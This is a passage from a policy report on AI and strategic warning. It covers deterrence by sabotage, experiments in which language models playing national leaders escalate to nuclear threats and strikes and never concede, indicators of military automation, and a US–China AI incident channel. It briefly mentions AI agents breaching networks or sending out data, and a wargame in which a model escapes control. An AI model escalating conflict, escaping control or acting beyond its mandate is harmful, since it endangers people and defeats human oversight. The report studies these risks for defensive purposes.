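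Secrecy also weakens the deterrent. The paper notes that training runs are unpredictable, so developers may mistake sabotage for bad luck. That protects the attacker, but a government that makes this mistake will try again. The paper proposes making each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, which would help keep the general threat credible even if nobody admitted to a particular attack.

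One proposed way to reduce the risk of escalation is for governments to agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build large data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. Governments would also improve their cyberattacks so that missile strikes are unnecessary. These measures would reduce the harm from a deliberate attack but would do less about accidents. If a stray AI agent broke into a rival's laboratory, the rival could easily mistake it for espionage or covert sabotage, and a well-known escalation ladder would make that mistake more likely.

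MAIM plausibly describes what a frightened government might do, so agencies should watch for preparations. It is much less convincing as a source of stability, and even "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed it, doesn't present the standoff as meant to last for decades.

### Language models as national leaders

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on how AI itself would behave in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, eight copies of a language model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, in three scenarios, one beginning after an invasion, one after a cyberattack, and one without any conflict. All five models escalated in some form,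 often suddenly, and most did so even in the scenario without conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers cautioned that the wording of their instructions had probably affected the results.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

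Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

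A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the questions about a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but chose a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

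Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the studies' designs. Payne's games had a winner, and each aggressive move set up the next, while each question from Jensen and colleagues stood alone.

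The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the crisis questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

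The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a simple game in which only their own side had nuclear weapons and launching them meant victory. The prompts differed only in language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the decision was a move in a game.

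### When governments consult models

These experiments don't show that a government with an AI adviser would start a nuclear war. The models faced no real losses, and people would still decide whether to follow their advice. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with human players on the same task. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and others did, and according to Payne, it found that the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But Rivera and colleagues cite research in which older wargames that relied heavily on computers were also more likely to end in nuclear use, so the abstract format may explain some of the aggression.

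The results are more useful as a warning about staff work. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a question, and five officers in a ministry each ask it once. There is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. If that officer briefs the minister and the officers haven't compared answers, the minister receives a random variation in the model's output as considered advice. Rivera and colleagues also worry that leaders could come to depend on such advice and approve it with little thought.

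An agency should test the exact system its government uses, because a ministry's instructions and documents could change how the model behaves. It should ask the same question many times, with and without a deadline, and in every language the staff use. If a rival's ministry relies on an open-weight model, the agency can download a copy and test that too. But it wouldn't have the ministry's instructions, so the results would only suggest what the rival's officials might be reading. Both sides would need to repeat the tests whenever they changed models. Exercises with human players can show whether officials follow the model's advice.

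### Signs of preparation

The table lists developments that could signal preparations for a faster or more automated war, or for sabotage of a rival's AI.

| Indicator | Worrying change | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Official texts treat a rival's AI lead as a threat to national survival | A general wants a bigger budget |
| Procurement | Repeat orders for software that connects sensors directly to weapons | A trial that never reaches the troops |
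| Exercises | Commanders get less time, or practise attacks on data centres | A one-off test of a worst case |
| Authority delegated to machines | Weapons fire unless someone objects in time | Automatic defence against incoming missiles |
| Dispersal of nuclear forces | Submarines and launchers leave their bases in unusual numbers | A scheduled exercise |
| Guarding of data centres | Air defences, troops or bunkers appear at AI sites | Protection against thieves or protesters |

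Delegated authority may be the most important of these and is the hardest to observe, since an armed force can change it with a software update. Intercepted training manuals or a source among the operators would be more useful than satellite images. Dispersal is much easier to see but ambiguous. It can be preparation for war, but it also makes weapons harder to destroy, so their owner has less reason to fire in a hurry.

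Guards at a data centre are ambiguous too. The owner might expect sabotage, might be planning to sabotage a rival and expect retaliation, or might be making the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that even rumours that a state was fortifying large data centres could cause alarm. In a general crisis, a government would probably disperse its missiles and guard its data centres at the same time, so an analyst shouldn't count these as two independent signs. Air defences that appeared in a calm period, and only around the sites of one project, would be stronger evidence.

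### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi jointly affirmed the same principle for the United States and China.

After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed more broadly that people should always be involved in military decisions and that "SI" "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent used "SI", short for superintelligence, as the administration's preferred term for AI.

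The first half of that sentence covers any military decision, while the second covers only major actions, and Bessent did not define "major". "Involved" is also a low standard. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's target list is involved, and so is a president who chooses between three options that a model wrote. A week after Bessent described the understanding in a CNBC interview, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

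The promise is weak evidence about either country's behaviour, because a government that planned to automate its forces would have almost as much reason to make it as one that didn't. It still has some diplomatic value, since each side can now ask the other what it means. AsiaOne reported that the presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written text setting out which actions count as major and how many people must approve them would be better evidence. Orders to the armed forces that match the promise, or exercises in which observers can watch officers overrule the software, would be stronger still.

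Talks on autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight, have also produced a promise with little detail. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November after five days of talks and a night of negotiation. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that, according to the chair, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), however, describes the outcome as more talks with no firm commitment.

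Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement left open whether the rules will bind anyone (The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026)). A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". The United States and Russia have the largest nuclear arsenals, so even a strong treaty might not cover the forces that matter most for deterrence.

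An agency should not lower its estimate of the danger because countries have begun drafting an agreement. It can track which definitions each country disputes, since a government that insists on an exception for unmanned submarines may intend to build them. An unmanned submarine that could follow a nuclear-armed one for weeks, with permission to attack if it lost contact with its base, would both speed up decisions and threaten second-strike capability.

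## Issuing a warning, and how warnings fail

Evidence that a rival is handing military decisions to software, or training AI agents to attack ports, is useful only once it reaches an official who can act on it. That official needs to know how probable the danger is, how good the evidence is, what would change the analysts' minds and which decision is now due. Officials should have agreed on that decision months earlier, when they were not under time pressure.

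### Stating the probability

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, meant about a 65% chance. A State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

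The British and American governments now fix the meaning of such words for their analysts.

| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
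| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the earlier example of an attack on ports, two signs raised the probability to about 39%. If analysts round this to 40%, British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility" and American analysts would call it "unlikely". An American official who read only the word "unlikely" might do nothing, although the probability is four times the level at which the agency in the example should raise an alert. Analysts should always put the number next to the word.

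Analysts should also state their confidence, as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability. American rules forbid them to put the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. One 40% estimate might draw on a year of intercepted orders, and another on two reports from port operators. Both justify the same precautions today, but one new report could move the second estimate to 10% or 80%. When confidence is low, officials should favour steps they can reverse and spend more on collecting evidence.

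When analysts combine indicators, they should account for those that have not appeared. If a hostile service would almost certainly test its access to a port's cranes before attacking, and good monitoring has detected no test, analysts should lower their estimate of the probability of an attack.

### Agreeing on decisions in advance

A simple formula shows when a precaution is worth taking:

break-even probability = cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

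The table applies it to the ports, with invented costs.

| Decision | Cost | Loss prevented if an attack comes | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff control rooms overnight and ask AI companies for logs | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Move dangerous cargo and prepare to run the cranes by hand | $10 million | $40 million | 25% |
| Disconnect cargo systems from the internet | $60 million | $100 million | 60% |

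If the probability of an attack is 40%, officials should staff the control rooms and move the cargo but leave the systems connected. If disconnecting the systems would prevent only $50 million of damage, it would not be worth doing even if the attack were certain.

Here is a short model warning. Everything in it is invented.

> **To the Minister of Transport, 14 March, 09:00.** There is a realistic possibility (about 40%) that country A's military intelligence service will use AI agents to disrupt cargo handling at our ports before 14 April. The agency's confidence is low. It has two independent signs, a burst of probing on port networks and an intercepted order to finish "harbour work" by April, but no source inside the unit. The most likely innocent explanation is that criminals are trying out a new open-weight model. The estimate would rise above 60% if intruders tested their access to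 the cranes. It would fall below 10% if the "harbour work" proved to be construction and the same probing appeared in countries that have no dispute with country A. Under the plan agreed in November, the minister should now order the ports to move dangerous cargo and prepare to run the cranes by hand. Disconnection is not yet justified. The director of port security is responsible for this warning and will report on progress by noon tomorrow. The warning expires on 21 March unless the agency renews it.

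An inspector can check this warning afterwards because it has a date, a number and a precise event. The director's name is just as important, because everyone then knows whom to ask if nothing happens.

### Who should supply the probability

Analysts can use secret evidence and answer for their judgement in front of a minister. Their forecasts are also better than their reputation suggests. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated, though somewhat underconfident. A panel of outside forecasters has less reason to fear displeasing a minister, and averaging many independent guesses cancels some of the errors. But a panel usually works from public information and may take days to reply.

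AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on public questions. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

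An earlier report, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), was more pessimistic. Written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and a security centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, it concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Wars and coups are rare, so there is little data to learn from, and a crisis can start with one person's impulse, as when a fruit seller set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring.

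The Metaculus results make the report's pessimism about forecasting in general out of date. They are less useful as evidence against its point about rare events, because most contest questions concern developments that people can check within weeks. Contestants also don't usually face an opponent who is trying to mislead them.

Balakrishnan and colleagues thought AI was especially promising for tracking more indicators of conflict and for working out possible consequences immediately after a shock, particularly in regions that analysts seldom watch. They wanted analysts to compare the outputs of several models and treat each as a data point rather than as finished intelligence. That advice still holds, because ten copies of one model may share a mistake, so their agreement proves little, and a model may be unreliable when assessing the company that made it.

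An agency can collect estimates from its analysts, the panel and the AI systems before sharing any of them. If the estimates are 40% from the analysts, 20% from the panel and 15% from the AI systems, the analysts should explain why theirs is higher. They may have secret evidence that the others lack, or have counted one report twice. Questions about AI itself need extra caution. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable noted that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have been unreliable, though experts have repeatedly moved their dates closer.

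### How warnings fail

Repeated false alarms make officials slower to act. In the spring of 1973 Israel's chief of staff prepared for an Egyptian attack that the head of military intelligence thought unlikely. The preparations were expensive and no attack came, so the intelligence chief looked right. That autumn he again judged war unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

Honest forecasting normally produces some needless alarms. If an agency issues warnings that each give a 40% chance of an attack, and its estimates are accurate, three warnings in a row will pass without an attack 22% of the time. Ten in a row will do so only 0.6% of the time, so a run that long would be good evidence that the agency exaggerates, unless its warnings led to precautions that stopped the attacks. An inspector can detect warning fatigue by measuring whether the time between an alert and the first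 action is growing. It is also a bad sign if officials have raised a threshold without recalculating the costs.

A warning can also fail because nobody is responsible for acting on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that help govern frontier AI, from the NSA to the Treasury. None of them is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding whether to release them or talking with rivals about reducing risk, and China has a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. An agency can recognise a warning that nobody is handling by its long list of recipients and by replies that say only "noted". In an extreme case, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unread in an inbox for public tips.

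Deception by the target is harder to spot because it looks like reassurance. Before the 1973 attack, Egypt had repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home, so the final call-up looked routine. A government could let its AI companies release mediocre models while it kept a much better one for its armed forces, and foreign testers would report that the country was falling behind. Analysts should be suspicious when most of the comforting evidence comes through channels the target controls. They can ask a colleague to plan the deception from the target's side, using the agency's list of indicators, and see which indicators would still reveal it.

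Pressure to please ministers usually shows in the changes between drafts. A 2004 inquiry into British intelligence on Iraq found that the government's public dossier had left out important warnings about how thin the evidence was. An inspector can compare the analysts' first version with the one the minister received. If the probability changed or the statement of confidence was removed, someone should be able to point to new evidence.

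Analysts can feel this pressure without being given an order. In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Dean Ball, who had left government by then, said he thought most of the Trump administration considered a runaway acceleration of AI research "overblown". Officials there worried more about losing the lead to China. An analyst in that government would have known that a warning about China would be more welcome than one about runaway AI research.

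Finally, warnings can fail because agencies depend on the companies they are assessing. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists the promises AI companies had made by July 2025 about alerting governments. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed more than its second level of safeguards. Google DeepMind said it "aims to share information" if a model reached a critical capability and posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced. In both cases, the company decides whether its own model meets the conditions for alerting the government.

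An agency depends too much on a company if every figure in its assessment of the company comes from the company itself, or if the company's comments on drafts only ever make them milder. Analysts who hope to work for the company next have a further reason to go easy on it. The agency should mark which figures the company supplied, which of those a second source has confirmed, and what the company withheld.

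### When a warning feeds the race

Even an accurate and independent warning can make the danger worse. In the late 1950s American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and politicians campaigned on the "missile gap". By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own force.

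Suppose two governments each raise spending on AI by 80% of any increase they believe the other has made. Country A's agency wrongly reports that country B has added $10 billion. A adds $8 billion in response. B sees this and adds $6.4 billion, A adds another $5.1 billion, and so on. In the end, B has added about $18 billion, which is more than the false report claimed, and A has added about $22 billion. If each side matched only half of the other's increases, B would add just $3.3 billion.

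A correct report can have the same effect. TIME reports that soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House that the American lead was narrowing and that President Trump should slash regulations. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump has since resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. The roundtable's participants also warned that governments may become too sensitive to perceived gaps in technology and miscalculate as a result.

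Staying silent about a rival's real progress would leave hospitals and armies unprepared, so agencies have to manage this risk in how they write their warnings. They can give a range that includes the possibility that the rival is further behind than it looks, and they can separate what the rival could do from what it seems to intend. Most importantly, they can pair the warning with measures that protect their own country without threatening the other one, such as replacing weak encryption. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, has said that the United States needs to worry more about "resilience and defense" (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). If the estimate later falls, the agency should report this as prominently as it reported the rise, though few agencies have much incentive to do so.

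### What exercises with people have found

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams play governments and companies racing to build AGI. TIME watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play it in Paris. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. No player spent anything on safety research that turn. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone.

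The game's ending is no evidence about the real world, because the designers believe that powerful and dangerous AI is coming soon and wrote the rules accordingly. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly events could go wrong. The players' choices are slightly better evidence. The teams distrusted one another and kept racing even after the moderator told them where this would lead, so a general warning of shared danger did not change their behavior.

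In the RAND games described earlier, the players' response depended on whom they blamed, so a warning that names only the most likely culprit could push a government into the wrong response. The Institute for Security and Technology used simulated crises to help develop its loss-of-control indicators. Kelly and Beall report in *Ahead of Beijing* that it has also taken this work to Shanghai and Beijing, where it quietly tested frameworks and looked for common ground. From 2022, officials also met in the White House Situation Room to play out American and Chinese moves in an AI race, but the results are classified.

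None of these exercises tested the wording of a warning, though that would be easy to test. An agency could give half the groups a vague warning and the other half one that includes a probability, a confidence level and the decision that is due, then compare how long each group took to act and whether its members agreed on what the warning meant.

### Publishing or keeping secrets

If an agency publishes an assessment, outsiders can find its mistakes, and port operators and hospitals can act on it. A minister will also find it harder to have the conclusion quietly rewritten. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain published much of what they knew about its plans. This didn't stop the invasion, but it made Russia's pretexts less believable and helped allies respond quickly.

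Secrecy protects sources and stops the target from learning which signs to hide. It can also avoid alarming a rival or giving its laboratories useful research ideas. But secrecy also shields bad analysis from criticism, and a secret assessment that leaks will cause more suspicion than a published one.

An agency should publish its judgement, the probability, its confidence and the broad reasons, but keep the sources, exact indicators and thresholds for action secret. Estimates of a rival's lead in AI need an extra check before publication because they are the most likely to encourage a race. But private companies and researchers also publish such estimates, so if the agency stays silent, the public will have only theirs.

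### The US–China channel

Sometimes the best recipient of a warning is the rival government. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link because ordinary diplomacy had been too slow. According to Lawfare, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had sent his telegrams by runner and could only hope that the runner would not stop along the way. Leaders later used the link during the Six Day War and other crises.

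Washington and Beijing agreed to set up something similar for AI after President Xi's visit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from the two governments. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

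Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A week later, Bessent was still describing a notification process he planned to propose. In a speech on 10 November, he again said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, while disputes over AI chips continued (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

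Both governments have some reason to want the channel. According to Brown, Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He thought Beijing had become more worried after the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

Experts disagree about how much the talks should cover. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls. The Center for American Progress wants the two sides to start discussing how to slow AI development. Slowing development may belong in the wider dialogue, but tying the channel to it would be a mistake, because a disagreement about pace could then block an urgent message.

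In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would define incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the regular U.S.-China military talks on safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit.

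Neither government has published a format for the messages. To keep an accident from looking like an attack, a message would need to contain at least:

- what the AI system did, when, and in which networks
- who owns it, and whether any government body ordered the operation or knew about it
- whether it is still running, and what the owner is doing to stop it
- what data it took or changed, and who has that data now
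- log extracts that the victim can compare with its own records
- what the sender does not yet know
- what the sender wants the other side to do, such as block certain addresses or delay retaliation
- a named contact and the time of the next message

The sender should not wait until it can fill in every line. It could send the first three points within an hour and promise the rest. The channel must also carry questions, because the victim may notice the incident first, as Hugging Face did. The victim could then send a short form with the question "is this yours?" and a deadline for the answer. Both sides need to practise using the channel, and someone has to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

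The channel's value also depends on how quickly companies detect what their agents have done. Suppose Chinese investigators find an American company's agent in a ministry's network and think an accident and a spying operation equally likely. If Washington would report 80% of real accidents within a day, and would falsely claim an accident in 5% of spying operations, a message would raise the probability of an accident to 94%, and a day of silence would lower it to 17%. But OpenAI took 54 days to document the Medicare breach. If companies are so slow that Washington can report only 5% of accidents within a day, the investigators would learn nothing from either a message or silence.
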